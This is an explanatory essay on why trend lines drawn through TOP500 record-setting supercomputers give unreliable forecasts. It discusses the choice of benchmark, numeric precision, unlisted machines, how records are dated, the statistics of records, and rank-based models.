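# Why short trends in record-setting computers make unreliable forecasts

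## What the record machines are and how a trend is drawn through them

A supercomputer is a very large computer, often filling a hall, that uses thousands or millions of processor cores on one calculation. Since June 1993, the TOP500 project has published a ranking of the world's 500 fastest twice a year. The machine in first place today is about 37 million times faster than the one that led the first list. Few technologies have such a long record of growth, and people who want to know how much computing power the world will have in ten years often draw a straight line through the last few machines to rank first on a logarithmic chart, then extend it to the year they want. Others do the same with the largest AI training runs. The method takes little work and has produced some good forecasts. How far to trust it depends on how many separate facts determine the line, which is hard to judge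 without looking at the machines.

### Measuring the speed of a supercomputer

Speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point number is stored as digits with an exponent, as in scientific notation. An operation is one addition or multiplication of two such numbers, and TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* specifies 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 decimal digits. The prefixes rise by factors of a thousand, from a gigaflop/s (10^9 operations per second) to a teraflop/s (10^12), a petaflop/s (10^15) and an exaflop/s (10^18).

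Manufacturers often quote a computer's theoretical peak speed, which is the number of operations a processor can finish in one clock cycle multiplied by the number of cycles per second and the number of processors. Real programs run slower than this because processors spend time waiting for data. TOP500 therefore ranks machines by their measured speed on a benchmark called Linpack (HPL in its current version for large machines). LineShine, the Chinese system now in first place, has a Linpack speed of 2.198 exaflop/s, about 80% of its peak, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

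The Linpack task is to solve n linear equations in n unknowns, where in general every unknown appears in every equation. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* specifies that the program must use a version of the elimination method taught in school, which takes about ⅔n³ operations. The speed is that count divided by the running time. Operators may choose n, and they tend to pick the largest problem that fits in memory. The CM-5, which led the first list, reached its best speed at n = 52,224. That problem requires roughly 95 trillion operations, which took the CM-5 about 26 minutes at 59.7 gigaflop/s. At its full Linpack rate, LineShine would do the same number of operations in 43 millionths of a second, though in practice so small a problem would leave most of the machine idle.

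The operation count comes from the formula, not from a tally made during the run. An algorithm that needed fewer operations would finish sooner and be credited with a speed the hardware never reached, so TOP500 forbids such algorithms. It also forbids doing most of the work in lower precision and correcting the answer afterwards. These rules have kept results from 1993 and 2026 comparable. They don't address whether solving equations is a good proxy for other uses of large computers, or the fact that some large machines are missing from the list.

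The ranking grew out of statistics on the supercomputer market that Hans Meuer, a computer scientist at the University of Mannheim, kept in the 1980s by counting installed machines. The count worked while everyone agreed on what a supercomputer was, but by the end of the decade new designs of very different sizes had made it meaningless. Meuer and a colleague, Erich Strohmaier, decided to rank the largest 500 systems instead, whatever their design. They accepted only measured results because vendors were circulating "outlandish" estimates for systems that did not work reliably or did not exist, according to *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015). Strohmaier thought the first list was a one-off job, according to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*. Five months later he and Meuer compiled it again to see how much had changed, and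 a new list has appeared every June and November since. The November 2026 list was the 68th.

### Twenty-two machines in 33 years

TOP500 keeps a short history of the machines that have led its list. The table shows sixteen of them, with each machine's speed on its first and last lists at No. 1. Most of the figures come from TOP500. Frontier's debut speed and Summit's later speeds come from a secondary compilation, *Fastest supercomputer by year*, and Frontier's last speed at No. 1 comes from *Recent Technology Trends in High-Performance Computing* (Konyukhov and Moskovsky, 2025).

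| Machine | Country | First list at No. 1 | Speed on that list | Speed on last list at No. 1 | Lists at No. 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CM-5 | US | June 1993 | 59.7 gigaflop/s | same | 1 |
| Numerical Wind Tunnel | Japan | Nov 1993 | 124.0 gigaflop/s | 170 gigaflop/s | 4 |
| CP-PACS | Japan | Nov 1996 | 368.2 gigaflop/s | same | 1 |
| ASCI Red | US | June 1997 | 1.068 teraflop/s | 2.379 teraflop/s | 7 |
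| ASCI White | US | Nov 2000 | 4.938 teraflop/s | 7.226 teraflop/s | 3 |
| Earth Simulator | Japan | June 2002 | 35.86 teraflop/s | same | 5 |
| BlueGene/L | US | Nov 2004 | 70.72 teraflop/s | 478.2 teraflop/s | 7 |
| Roadrunner | US | June 2008 | 1.026 petaflop/s | 1.105 petaflop/s | 3 |
| K computer | Japan | June 2011 | 8.16 petaflop/s | 10.51 petaflop/s | 2 |
| Tianhe-2 | China | June 2013 | 33.86 petaflop/s | same | 6 |
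| Sunway TaihuLight | China | June 2016 | 93.01 petaflop/s | same | 4 |
| Summit | US | June 2018 | 122.3 petaflop/s | 148.6 petaflop/s | 4 |
| Fugaku | Japan | June 2020 | 415.5 petaflop/s | 442.0 petaflop/s | 4 |
| Frontier | US | June 2022 | 1.102 exaflop/s | 1.206 exaflop/s | 5 |
| El Capitan | US | Nov 2024 | 1.742 exaflop/s | 1.809 exaflop/s | 3 |
| LineShine | China | June 2026 | 2.198 exaflop/s | same (still first) | 2 so far |

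Six more machines led for one or two lists each, bringing the total to 22: Intel's XP/S 140 in June 1994, Hitachi's SR2201 in June 1996, Jaguar from November 2009, Tianhe-1A in November 2010, Sequoia in June 2012 and Titan in November 2012. Anyone rebuilding the series should take each speed from the list on which the machine ranked first, because operators keep tuning and enlarging their systems. For example, TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) lists Frontier at 1.353 exaflop/s, a speed it never reached while it led.

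Plotted against time, the top speed looks like a staircase. Tianhe-2 held first place at the same speed on six consecutive lists, from June 2013 to November 2015, and its successor, TaihuLight, was 2.7 times as fast. The Earth Simulator was almost five times as fast as the machine it displaced, an increase that TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004* calls "unparalleled in the history of the TOP500", and the record then stayed at that speed for five lists. A flat stretch with no new record is called a plateau. The latest one may already have begun, since TOP500 (2026) reported in November that the top ten had not changed since June.

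The top speed did not change in 30 of the 67 half-year intervals between the 68 lists. On a logarithmic scale, the ten largest jumps account for 56% of the total rise since 1993. Growth has been even more concentrated in recent years. The top speed has risen 65-fold since June 2013, and three machines (TaihuLight, Fugaku and Frontier) account for 71% of that rise on the same scale.

So the 68 list dates give only 38 different speeds. Even 38 overstates the number of separate projects, since many of the smaller steps come from upgrades or new measurements of the same machine. BlueGene/L set four records. Its operators doubled its size by June 2005, doubled it again by that November, and expanded it once more in 2007, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from November 2004 to November 2007*. El Capitan's step from 1.742 to 1.809 exaflop/s, reported in insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025), came from measuring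 the same machine again.

Counting machines rather than speeds reduces the number to 22, and some of those machines are related. CP-PACS was an extension of the SR2201, which it replaced at the top, and had the same manufacturer. ASCI Red and ASCI White both came from one US government defence computing programme. The exact number of independent observations in the series is hard to determine, but it is probably somewhat below 22 and certainly far below 68.

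### Fitting the line and finding the doubling time

An ordinary chart of the series is nearly useless, because if LineShine's bar were a metre high, the Earth Simulator's would be 0.016 millimetres. Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 petaflop/s takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude, or OOM. A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year forms a straight line on this scale, and the slope of the line is the growth rate in OOM per year.

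The crudest way to get a slope is to join the two ends. LineShine's speed is 7.57 OOM above the CM-5's, and 33 years separate their debuts, which gives 0.229 OOM per year. To turn a slope into a doubling time, note that a doubling is 0.301 OOM (the base-10 logarithm of 2). Hence

doubling time in months = 12 × 0.301 / slope in OOM per year

and for the whole series 12 × 0.301 / 0.229 is just under 16 months.

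Joining the first and last points ignores the data between them, so most forecasters make a log-linear fit. They write the trend as log₁₀(speed) = a + b × time and choose a and b to minimize the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the data points and the line. The slope b means that speed grows by a factor of 10^b each year. In *TOP500 List's Twice-Yearly Snapshots of World's Fastest Supercomputers Develop Into Big Picture*, Strohmaier fitted an exponential curve of this kind to the first ten years of lists. He extended it and expected a 100-teraflop/s machine by 2005 and a petaflop/s machine towards the end of the decade. BlueGene/L met the first date and Roadrunner met the second.

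A more recent fit shows how a straight trend line can miss a record that rises in steps. Konyukhov and Moskovsky, two supercomputing specialists in Moscow, fitted a line to the top speed on the twenty lists from June 2013 to November 2022 and found a slope of 0.08337 OOM per list. With two lists a year, that is 0.167 OOM per year, or annual growth of 47%, and a doubling time of about 22 months. Their line starts at 21 petaflop/s, well below the actual leader, Tianhe-2, at 33.9. By November 2015 the line has climbed to 55 petaflop/s, well above Tianhe-2, which is still the leader at 33.9.

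Least squares counts Tianhe-2's six appearances as six separate points, each of which affects the line. The textbook formula for the slope's uncertainty also assumes that each point's error is independent of the one before. That assumption is false on a plateau, because once the line rises above the top speed, it stays above until somebody builds a faster machine. A forecaster who includes every list date will therefore get a margin of error that is too small.

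Strohmaier and colleagues fitted a trend to the November leaders from 1993 to 2014 and found growth by a factor of 1.89 a year, which is 0.276 OOM per year, or a doubling time of 13 months. Over ten years, that rate multiplies the top speed by about 580, while Konyukhov and Moskovsky's rate multiplies it by about 46. Both are competent fits to the same series, but their windows overlap by only a couple of years. The forecast error in OOM from a wrong slope grows in proportion to the horizon, so a slope that is off by 0.1 OOM per year, roughly the difference between these two fits, puts a ten-year forecast off by a factor of ten.

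Forecasts often rest on only a few record machines. A log-linear fit through the five most recent leaders, each at its debut (Summit, Fugaku, Frontier, El Capitan and LineShine), has a slope of 0.154 orders of magnitude per year, a doubling time of between 23 and 24 months. Without Summit, the oldest, the slope drops to 0.117 and the doubling time lengthens to 31 months. Over ten years, the first line projects growth by a factor of 34 and the second by a factor of 15. Because removing one machine more than halves the projection, the last four or five records are a poor basis for a ten-year forecast.

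## Deciding what "fastest" measures and which machines are missing

The choice of benchmark can matter more than the choice of machines. Changing the benchmark while keeping the same dates can cut a ten-year projection by 90%.

TOP500 also publishes results from two benchmarks other than Linpack. HPCG (High-Performance Conjugate Gradient) solves a large set of linear equations, as Linpack does, but each unknown appears in only a few of them. Simulations of heat or airflow produce such equations because each point in space depends directly only on its neighbours. The processor does little arithmetic on each number it fetches, so the score depends mostly on how fast the machine can move data. HPL-MxP solves the same kind of problem as Linpack but allows the lower-precision shortcut that TOP500 bars from the main ranking.

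Fugaku led on all three in November 2020, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2020). The table compares its scores with the best from June 2026, which come from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) and TOP500's announcement of LineShine's debut.

| Benchmark | Record in Nov 2020 | Record in June 2026 | Growth | Doubling time | Growth over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPL-MxP | 2.0 exaflop/s (Fugaku) | 16.7 exaflop/s (El Capitan) | 8.4 times | 1.8 years | 45 times |
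| Linpack | 442 petaflop/s (Fugaku) | 2,198 petaflop/s (LineShine) | 5.0 times | 2.4 years | 18 times |
| HPCG | 16.0 petaflop/s (Fugaku) | 22.0 petaflop/s (LineShine) | 1.4 times | 12 years | 1.8 times |

Fugaku's HPCG score is 3.6% of its Linpack score, while the figure for LineShine and El Capitan is about 1%. Designers have added arithmetic units faster than they have increased the memory speed needed to supply them with data. In November 2025, El Capitan's record HPCG score was still only 9% above Fugaku's five-year-old result.

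The 12-year figure is somewhat suspect, though, because the comparison starts just after a big jump. Summit, the previous HPCG leader, scored 2.93 petaflop/s, and Fugaku debuted at 13.4 petaflop/s in June 2020, according to TOP500 (2020). Starting from Summit in November 2019 removes most of the difference between the benchmarks, giving doubling times of 2.3 years on HPCG and 1.7 years on Linpack. The HPCG data are also incomplete, since JUPITER Booster, the German machine in fifth place on Linpack, has no HPCG result.

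The right benchmark depends on what the forecast is for. Someone planning climate models should probably care more about HPCG. Someone interested in AI should care about low-precision arithmetic, which HPL-MxP measures. LineShine comes fourth on that benchmark, so a chart of HPL-MxP records would have no new point in June 2026. Linpack's main advantage is 33 years of comparable results.

### Peak speed and the length of the numbers

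El Capitan has a higher theoretical peak than LineShine, at 2.821 exaflop/s against 2.736, but it reaches only 64% of its peak on Linpack, while LineShine reaches 80%. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which runs El Capitan, quotes the peak, as Scientific American's *China’s LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings* pointed out. Readers can therefore find two speeds for El Capitan, with the peak 56% higher than the Linpack result.

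Using peak speeds throughout changes the slope little. The highest peak among the leading machines rose 5.3 times between Fugaku and El Capitan, close to the 5.0 times on Linpack. Mixing the two measures distorts the slope more. Linpack speeds at both ends give a doubling time of 29 months, but a line from Fugaku's Linpack speed to El Capitan's peak gives 25, and one from Fugaku's peak to LineShine's Linpack speed gives 33. The five fastest machines on the June 2026 list all deliver between 51% and 82% of their peak on Linpack, so mixing the measures introduces an error of about a factor of two at most. An error that large shifts the slope by 0.06 OOM per year over a five-year window, and by less than 0.01 over 33 years.

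Milestones are ambiguous in the same way. An exascale machine reaches an exaflop/s, but TOP500's *China Spills Details on Exascale Prototypes* reported that China had set its exascale target in peak speed, while most other countries meant Linpack speed. In 2021 The Next Platform, a trade publication, complained that many centres announcing exascale had reached it only in peak speed with 32-bit numbers.

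The length of the numbers matters much more than the choice between peak and Linpack. A 16-bit number holds only about three decimal digits, and an 8-bit number about one. Chips can move and multiply short numbers much faster, and AI training tolerates the lost accuracy. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers in the late 2010s and have since begun moving to 8-bit. It compares Fugaku with Eagle, a Microsoft cloud system built from Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which is 1.3 times as fast on Linpack and almost seven times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic.

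If a chart showed 64-bit peak speeds for its early machines and 8-bit peaks for its later ones, Eagle would appear at 29 exaflop/s instead of 0.85. The change in precision alone would raise its plotted speed by a factor of 34, or 1.5 OOM. If Eagle were the last point in a ten-year window, a line joining the first and last points would be too steep by 0.15 OOM per year, which is about as large as the entire slope through the last five Linpack leaders.

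Some of this jump is real progress, since a company that can train in 8-bit arithmetic gets more training done. But precision can't keep falling for long, because going from 64 bits to 8 takes three halvings, and three more would leave a single bit. Someone who extends such a line for another ten years is in effect assuming that AI developers will train in 1-bit arithmetic.

Pilz and colleagues kept their main series at 16 bits for this reason, though they acknowledged that it misses what companies gained from 8-bit training. For the leading company-owned systems, they found growth of 2.7 times a year at 16 bits, and 3.0 times when they counted each system at its fastest precision. Over ten years, the higher rate gives a figure almost three times as high.

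The Linpack series has no such jump because TOP500 has held the precision fixed. The current call for entries, TOP500 (2026), also rules out programs that imitate 64-bit arithmetic with a chip's integer units. If the organisers relaxed that rule, the record could rise without new hardware.

### Machines that never reach the list

Owners choose whether to enter their machines in the TOP500, and the big gaps in the list come from owners who don't enter. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) names China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois among these owners. TOP500 can also reject or remove entries, and it excludes systems assembled only to run Linpack.

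The missing Chinese machines affected which computer ranked first. In 2019, a provisional version of the list reportedly included two Chinese systems with Linpack speeds of about 260 and 315 petaflop/s, but their entries later disappeared. Summit led the published list at 148.6 petaflop/s. Data Center Dynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers* relays that report, along with a November 2021 talk by David Kahaner, founder of the Asian Technology Information Program. Kahaner put the Linpack speeds of two Chinese machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, at 1.05 and 1.3 exaflop/s, respectively. Fugaku led the list at the time with 0.442 exaflop/s.

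Nobody has verified those two figures in the way TOP500 verifies its entries. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021), a paper about simulating quantum circuits on the new Sunway machine, gives some support for their scale. It reports a sustained 1.2 exaflop/s in 32-bit arithmetic and 4.4 in mixed precision, though neither number is comparable with a Linpack result. Jack Dongarra, one of the people behind TOP500, has long said that Chinese researchers told him they weren't allowed to submit, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*. The aim was apparently to avoid attention from Washington, which had put several Chinese supercomputing organisations under trade restrictions.

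A missing machine always lowers the level of the series. Its effect on the slope depends on when it is missing. If the fastest listed machine always had a third of the speed of the fastest machine in existence, every point would sit 0.48 OOM too low and the slope would be correct. The slope goes wrong when that share changes:

error in slope = log₁₀(share at the end / share at the start) / years between them

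In November 2021 Fugaku had 34% of Tianhe-3's reported speed. If we exclude commercial machines and assume that nobody is hiding a public machine faster than LineShine, the fastest listed machine's share of the actual top speed rose to 100% by June 2026, and the formula gives an error of 0.10 OOM per year. Over this period, the top speed doubled every two years if we count only listed machines, but every six years if we start from Tianhe-3.

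Before 2021, the same omission made growth look too slow. From TaihuLight's debut in June 2016 to Fugaku's speed in November 2021, the doubling time is 29 months. Replacing Fugaku with Tianhe-3 shortens it to 17 months.

LineShine was itself unlisted until the day it took first place, so its record depended on a decision to publish as well as on building the machine. Addison Snell, who runs the analyst firm Intersect360 Research, told Reuters that the surprise was LineShine's disclosure rather than its speed. Other big Chinese systems have not followed it onto the list so far, as TOP500 (2026) noted in November 2026.

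Commercial AI clusters are the larger gap today. According to Pilz and colleagues, companies keep them off the list because a Linpack run takes a valuable machine and its engineers off paid work, and competitors can learn from a published score how much computing power a company has. The researchers' own dataset covers only a small part of the world's AI computing capacity. Its largest system in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, and El Capitan had 22% of Colossus's speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

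Colossus might well have led on Linpack too. It had about 200,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, and Eagle reached 0.56 exaflop/s on Linpack with roughly 14,400 H100s. Scaling by the number of chips gives Colossus between 7 and 8 exaflop/s, more than three times LineShine's speed. Nobody has published a Linpack run for Colossus, and this estimate is generous because a cluster that large would probably lose some efficiency. But if it is roughly right, the top speed doubled about every 16 months between Tianhe-3 in November 2021 and Colossus in March 2025. The doubling time over the same few years is therefore two years, six years or 16 months, depending on whether the forecaster counts only listed machines, adds the Chinese ones, or adds the commercial ones as well.

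The gap between company and public systems has also been widening. Between 2019 and early 2025, the 16-bit performance of the leading company systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year and that of the leading public systems by a factor of 1.9, a difference of 0.15 OOM per year. A forecaster who looks only at public machines will underestimate growth in the largest machines by that amount for as long as the difference lasts. According to a Chinese news report, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), only 27 new systems joined the November 2026 TOP500 list, the fewest ever, and the list's organisers said that growth had moved to "AI factories".

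### Choosing the date for each record

Every point on the chart also needs a date, and there are usually several to choose from: the announcement, the planned opening, the first day of operation, the benchmark run and the publication of the list. TOP500 sets only the publication date. Its November list accepts systems installed by the first of the month, so a machine finished two weeks later isn't listed until June. If LineShine had been ready in mid-November 2025, the true doubling time since Fugaku would be 26 months instead of 29. A seven-month delay has little effect on the doubling time measured over the full 33 years.

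Pilz and colleagues usually date a system from the first report that it exists, and expect most of their dates to be a few weeks to a few months late. A constant delay shifts the trend line later without changing its slope. Plotting past machines at their listing dates and future machines at their planned dates is a bigger danger, because large computers tend to arrive late.

El Capitan shows how much this can matter. In 2021 its builders expected to install it at the end of 2022 and hand it over in 2023, and Data Center Dynamics gave its speed as "2+ exaflops", which was probably a peak figure. Frontier reached 1.102 exaflop/s in June 2022. A forecaster who then added El Capitan at 2 exaflop/s in mid-2023 would have calculated a doubling time of 14 months between the two machines. El Capitan actually appeared in November 2024 with 1.742 exaflop/s on Linpack, so the doubling time was 44 months.

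A year later El Capitan's speed rose to 1.809 exaflop/s, in what TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe’s First Exascale System* (2025) called "a significant remeasurement". The new speed belongs in the No. 1 series, but it is weak evidence about how fast people build bigger machines, since the gain was under 4% and the machine already existed.

Fugaku's rise from 415.5 to 442.0 petaflop/s did involve more hardware. According to RIKEN (2020), the Japanese research institute that operates Fugaku, the first run used only part of the machine, and the second used all 158,976 of its nodes (the separate computers that make up the system). But the extra hardware came from finishing a machine that was already on the chart.

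One way to handle such cases is to give each machine a single point at its debut date, but the result still depends on which speed is used. If the fit through the last five leaders uses each machine's speed on its last list at No. 1 instead of its debut speed, the slope drops from 0.154 to 0.145 OOM per year and the ten-year growth factor from 34 to 28. The older leaders gained from upgrades and tuning that LineShine has not yet had time for, so the second fit compares mature machines with a new one. Debut speeds are probably fairer, although some machines debut half-finished.

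### Checking a published chart

A reader can test most of this in a few minutes, without access to the author's data:

- Find El Capitan, or another machine with well-known figures. A value of 1.742 or 1.809 exaflop/s is a Linpack speed, 2.821 is the peak, and 16.7 is the HPL-MxP score. If the chart covers AI clusters and gives no number of bits, it isn't safe to compare them with anything on the TOP500.
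- Do the same for the first and last points, which have the most influence on the slope. If they use different measures, put both on the same one and work out the doubling time again.
- Remove anything that was only planned or under construction when the author drew the chart.
- Count the machines as well as the points, and look for the same name appearing twice.
- Add the largest missing machine with a reported speed, such as Tianhe-3 at 1.3 exaflop/s in 2021, and see how far the slope moves. If it moves by more than the author's stated margin of error, that margin covers only the scatter of the machines that somebody chose to report.

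## Deciding whether to use the single fastest machine

A chart of record machines uses only the fastest computer from each TOP500 list. Because that computer was chosen for being the fastest, its speed depends not only on how good the technology was but also on how many machines people built and how much those machines differed. A line through the records extends all three into the future, and how much this distorts the forecast depends on which of the three has been changing.

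### Records without progress

Imagine a technology that has stopped improving. Builders finish one machine a year, and each machine's speed is a random draw from the same distribution. The first machine is automatically a record. The second has a one-in-two chance of beating it. The third has a one-in-three chance of being the fastest so far, because each of the three is equally likely to be the best. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, give the general rule: the nth draw sets a record with probability 1/n, whatever the shape of the distribution, as long as no two draws tie. The expected number of records in n draws is therefore

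1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

which is about 2.9 for ten draws. A chart of the records would typically show three machines, each faster than the last, and a line through them would slope upward because a record series can't fall.

The wider the spread of the draws, the steeper the line. The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution (the bell curve) averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of a hundred averages 2.51. Suppose the logarithm of speed has a standard deviation of 0.5 OOM, so about two thirds of machines are within a factor of three of the typical one. After ten years the record would be 0.77 OOM above the typical machine, or about six times as fast. A forecaster would see the top speed double every three and a half years even though the field was not improving.

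Supercomputers do improve, of course. If every list were a fresh draw with no trend, 68 lists would produce 4.8 records on average, and the No. 1 series has 38. Franke and colleagues also worked out what happens when the draws get steadily better. In their model, which other statisticians first used for sports records in improving populations, the nth result is

Xₙ = Yₙ + c × n

where Yₙ is a random draw and c is the improvement per step. Records no longer become rarer and rarer, and their frequency settles at a constant level. For one convenient distribution, the Gumbel (a bell-like curve with a longer upper tail), that level is 1 − e^(−c), with c measured in units of the distribution's scale. With one machine a year, a spread of 0.5 OOM and the long-run trend of 0.229 OOM per year, 44% of machines would set a record. Halving the trend lowers the figure to 25%.

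The same formula gives the height of the record above the trend. In this example, the gap grows for the first few years and stops growing once the record is about twice as fast as that year's typical machine. After that, both rise by c a year on average. So picking the fastest machine doesn't by itself distort the growth rate, provided that the number of builders and the spread of their results stay the same.

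### When selection changes the slope

If the technology again stays fixed but the number of builders grows from 10 to 100 in five years, the expected best machine moves from 1.54 to 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.5 OOM, the best machine gains 0.48 OOM, becoming about three times faster, while the typical machine stays the same. The record rises by 0.097 OOM per year, nearly two thirds of the slope through the last five Linpack leaders.

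Extending that line for another ten years projects a further ninefold gain. If the number of builders stays at 100, the true gain is close to nothing. Even if the number keeps growing tenfold every five years, to 10,000, the best machine improves only 4.7-fold, because each tenfold increase in builders raises the maximum by a smaller factor than the one before.

Nobody publishes a count of serious attempts at first place, so it is hard to tell how much this has affected the TOP500. Probably only a handful of national programmes can afford to try. Going from three builders to five would make the best machine only about 1.4 times faster. The builders also watch each other, so their machines aren't independent draws. A laboratory that wants first place has to beat the current leader, but gains little extra prestige from beating it by a factor of ten. The problem is probably worse for AI training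 runs, because many companies have entered within a few years. The research group Epoch AI has warned against fitting a trend to the record-setting runs alone.

A change in the spread of machine speeds also changes the slope of the trend line. With 100 builders, widening the spread from 0.4 to 0.5 orders of magnitude makes the fastest machine 1.8 times faster but leaves the typical machine's speed unchanged.

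The date of the forecast also matters, because part of an exceptional machine's lead comes from luck or an unusually large budget, and the next few machines will on average be closer to the trend. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In most data it appears as a fall after an extreme value, but a series of records can't fall, so it levels off instead.

Suppose two forecasters want to predict the top speed in November 2004, and both use the growth factor of 1.89 a year that Strohmaier and colleagues later measured for the No. 1 series. One starts from ASCI White's 7.2 teraflop/s in November 2001 and gets 49 teraflop/s. The other starts from the Earth Simulator's 35.9 teraflop/s one list later and gets 176. The actual leader, BlueGene/L, reached 70.7, so the first forecast was closer and the second was 2.5 times too high. A year later, BlueGene/L had reached 281 teraflop/s, and the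 second forecast, now 333, was closer than the first, now 92. Starting one list later raises the forecast by a factor of 3.6, and it isn't obvious in advance which starting point is better.

Across the whole series, machines that beat the previous record by more tended to stay in first place longer, but the link is weak. Six machines reached about two and a half times the previous record or more: ASCI Red, the Earth Simulator, the K computer, TaihuLight, Fugaku and Frontier. They stayed in first place for 4.5 lists on average, compared with 2.7 for the fourteen other machines that took first place from a predecessor and have since lost it. The K computer, for example, more than tripled the record but lost first place after a year.

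Record statistics give some reason to expect such gaps. When Franke and colleagues simulated several distributions with a trend, a record on one draw made a record on the next less likely. In *Correlations between record events in sequences of random variables*, Wergen, Franke and Krug (2011) found that the correlation can be positive or negative, depending on how quickly the distribution's extreme values thin out. A forecaster who treats records as independent will therefore get the margin of error wrong. Whether it is too wide or too narrow depends on the shape of the distribution's tail, and twenty-two machines are far too few to establish that shape.

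### Predicting by rank

One way to avoid the noise at the top of the Top500 list is to track a lower rank. In *On the Interpretation of Top500 Data* (1999), Dror Feitelson, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, suggested that No. 500 "may be more representative" of high-performance computing as a whole than the strongest machine.

Feitelson found two regularities in the year-end lists up to 1998. The speed of the No. 500 machine doubled every year, and each machine's rank also doubled every year as newer ones pushed it down. Together these imply that speed is inversely proportional to rank. This year's No. 250 will be next year's No. 500, and next year's No. 500 will be twice as fast as this year's. Since a machine doesn't speed up as it moves down the list, No. 250 must already be twice as fast as No. 500. By the same reasoning, No. 125 is four times as fast as No.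 500.

This rule fitted the lists of 1994 and 1995 very well and later ones less well. It never worked at the very top, where the machines were always slower than it predicted. On the first list, the CM-5 was about 150 times as fast as No. 500, not the predicted 500 times. The top of the list also changed unevenly, with little movement from 1993 to 1995 and a burst of new machines from 1996 to 1998.

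In a second paper, *The Supercomputer Industry in Light of the Top500 Data* (2005), Feitelson fitted a separate growth rate to each rank over the years 1997 to 2003. Speed doubled every 13.5 months at No. 500 and every 16.6 months at No. 16. He gave no figure for the highest ranks because the data there were too noisy. He then combined the growth over time with the drop in speed down the list:

speed at rank r in year t = speed at rank r₀ in year t₀ × (r₀/r)^0.7 × 2^((t − t₀)/1.15)

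As a check, Feitelson started from the No. 500 machine of 1997, at 9.5 gigaflop/s, and calculated 1.09 teraflop/s for the No. 100 machine of 2003. The true figure was 1.14 teraflop/s, an error of under 5%. The constants in the formula came from the same years, which makes the close match less impressive. But Feitelson also forecast that the No. 1 machine would reach a petaflop/s in 2008 or 2009, and Roadrunner did so in June 2008.

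The formula is much less accurate for the top machine in any particular year. From the same 1997 starting point, it predicts 8.2 teraflop/s for No. 1 in November 2001, when ASCI White ran at 7.2, and 15 teraflop/s for November 2002, when the Earth Simulator ran at 35.9.

The lower rank loses its advantage over a longer horizon. Extended to June 2026, the formula gives 275 petaflop/s for No. 500 and 21 exaflop/s for No. 1. The actual speeds in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) are 2.66 petaflop/s and 2.198 exaflop/s, so the formula is too high by a factor of about a hundred for No. 500 and about ten for No. 1. Feitelson never proposed using it over three decades, and I would not fault the paper for this. But the No. 500 forecast was further off even though that series has much less scatter than the No. 1 series, so low scatter around a past trend is weak evidence that the trend will last.

 

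Feitelson attributed the slow growth at the top to a practical limit on processor counts. Since 1997 almost no machine had used more than about 10,000 processors, apparently because larger ones were too hard to manage and broke down too often. Lower-ranked machines were still adding processors, so they grew faster. Feitelson expected somebody to exceed the limit, and pointed to BlueGene/L, then in development with a design of 65,536 nodes. Once builders had exceeded it, the top machines no longer had this reason to lag behind.

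### The slowdown of 2008 and 2013

In June 2008 the speed of the No. 500 machine had grown slightly less than usual, and few people noticed. The change was plain six years later, when TOP500's *Highlights* (2014) reported that the speed of No. 500 had grown by 90% a year from 1994 to 2008 and by only 55% a year since. Over ten years, the first rate multiplies speed by about 600 and the second by 80.

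The combined speed of all 500 machines kept to its old trend for five years longer, until its growth slowed in June 2013, according to The Next Platform (2019), reporting on a talk by Strohmaier. The Next Platform described the slowdown in the No. 1 series as "a bit harder to discern".

Among the November leaders in the paper by Strohmaier and colleagues, top speed grew by 83% a year from 1993 to 2008 and by 77% a year from 2008 to 2014. These rates use only the first and last years of each period, and they show that growth had hardly slowed. But by the end of 2014, Tianhe-2 had led four lists at the same speed, and someone watching only first place could not have told whether growth was slowing until the next machine arrived. ASCI Red, the Earth Simulator and BlueGene/L had all led for longer, and faster machines had always followed.

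A forecaster who noticed that growth had already slowed lower on the list would have done much better. Starting from Tianhe-2's speed in November 2014, the fitted No. 1 growth rate of 1.89 times a year gives 70 exaflop/s for November 2026, which is 32 times LineShine's speed of 2.2 exaflop/s. The newer No. 500 rate of 1.55 times a year gives 6.5 exaflop/s, or three times LineShine's speed. The same slowdown affected several forecasts of the first exascale machine.

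Strohmaier and colleagues traced the slowdown at the bottom of the list to the number of processor sockets, each of which holds one chip. In a sample of new machines without accelerators or other special processors, speed per socket grew steadily by a factor of 1.45 a year throughout. The number of sockets per machine grew by a factor of 1.29 a year until 2008 and 1.07 afterwards. Multiplying 1.45 by 1.07 gives about 1.55, which matches the new growth rate of No. 500. On these figures, chips kept improving at the same rate, but buyers increased the number per machine more slowly.

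In the 2019 talk, Strohmaier put more weight on the end of Dennard scaling. Until about 2005, chipmakers could raise clock speeds without using more power, because smaller transistors needed less of it. That stopped when the transistors became so small that leaking current overheated the chips. This explanation fits the socket data only if buyers responded to disappointing new chips by buying fewer of them. Strohmaier argued that commercial customers, who own most of the machines near the bottom of the list, are sensitive to price and so postponed purchases or bought smaller systems.

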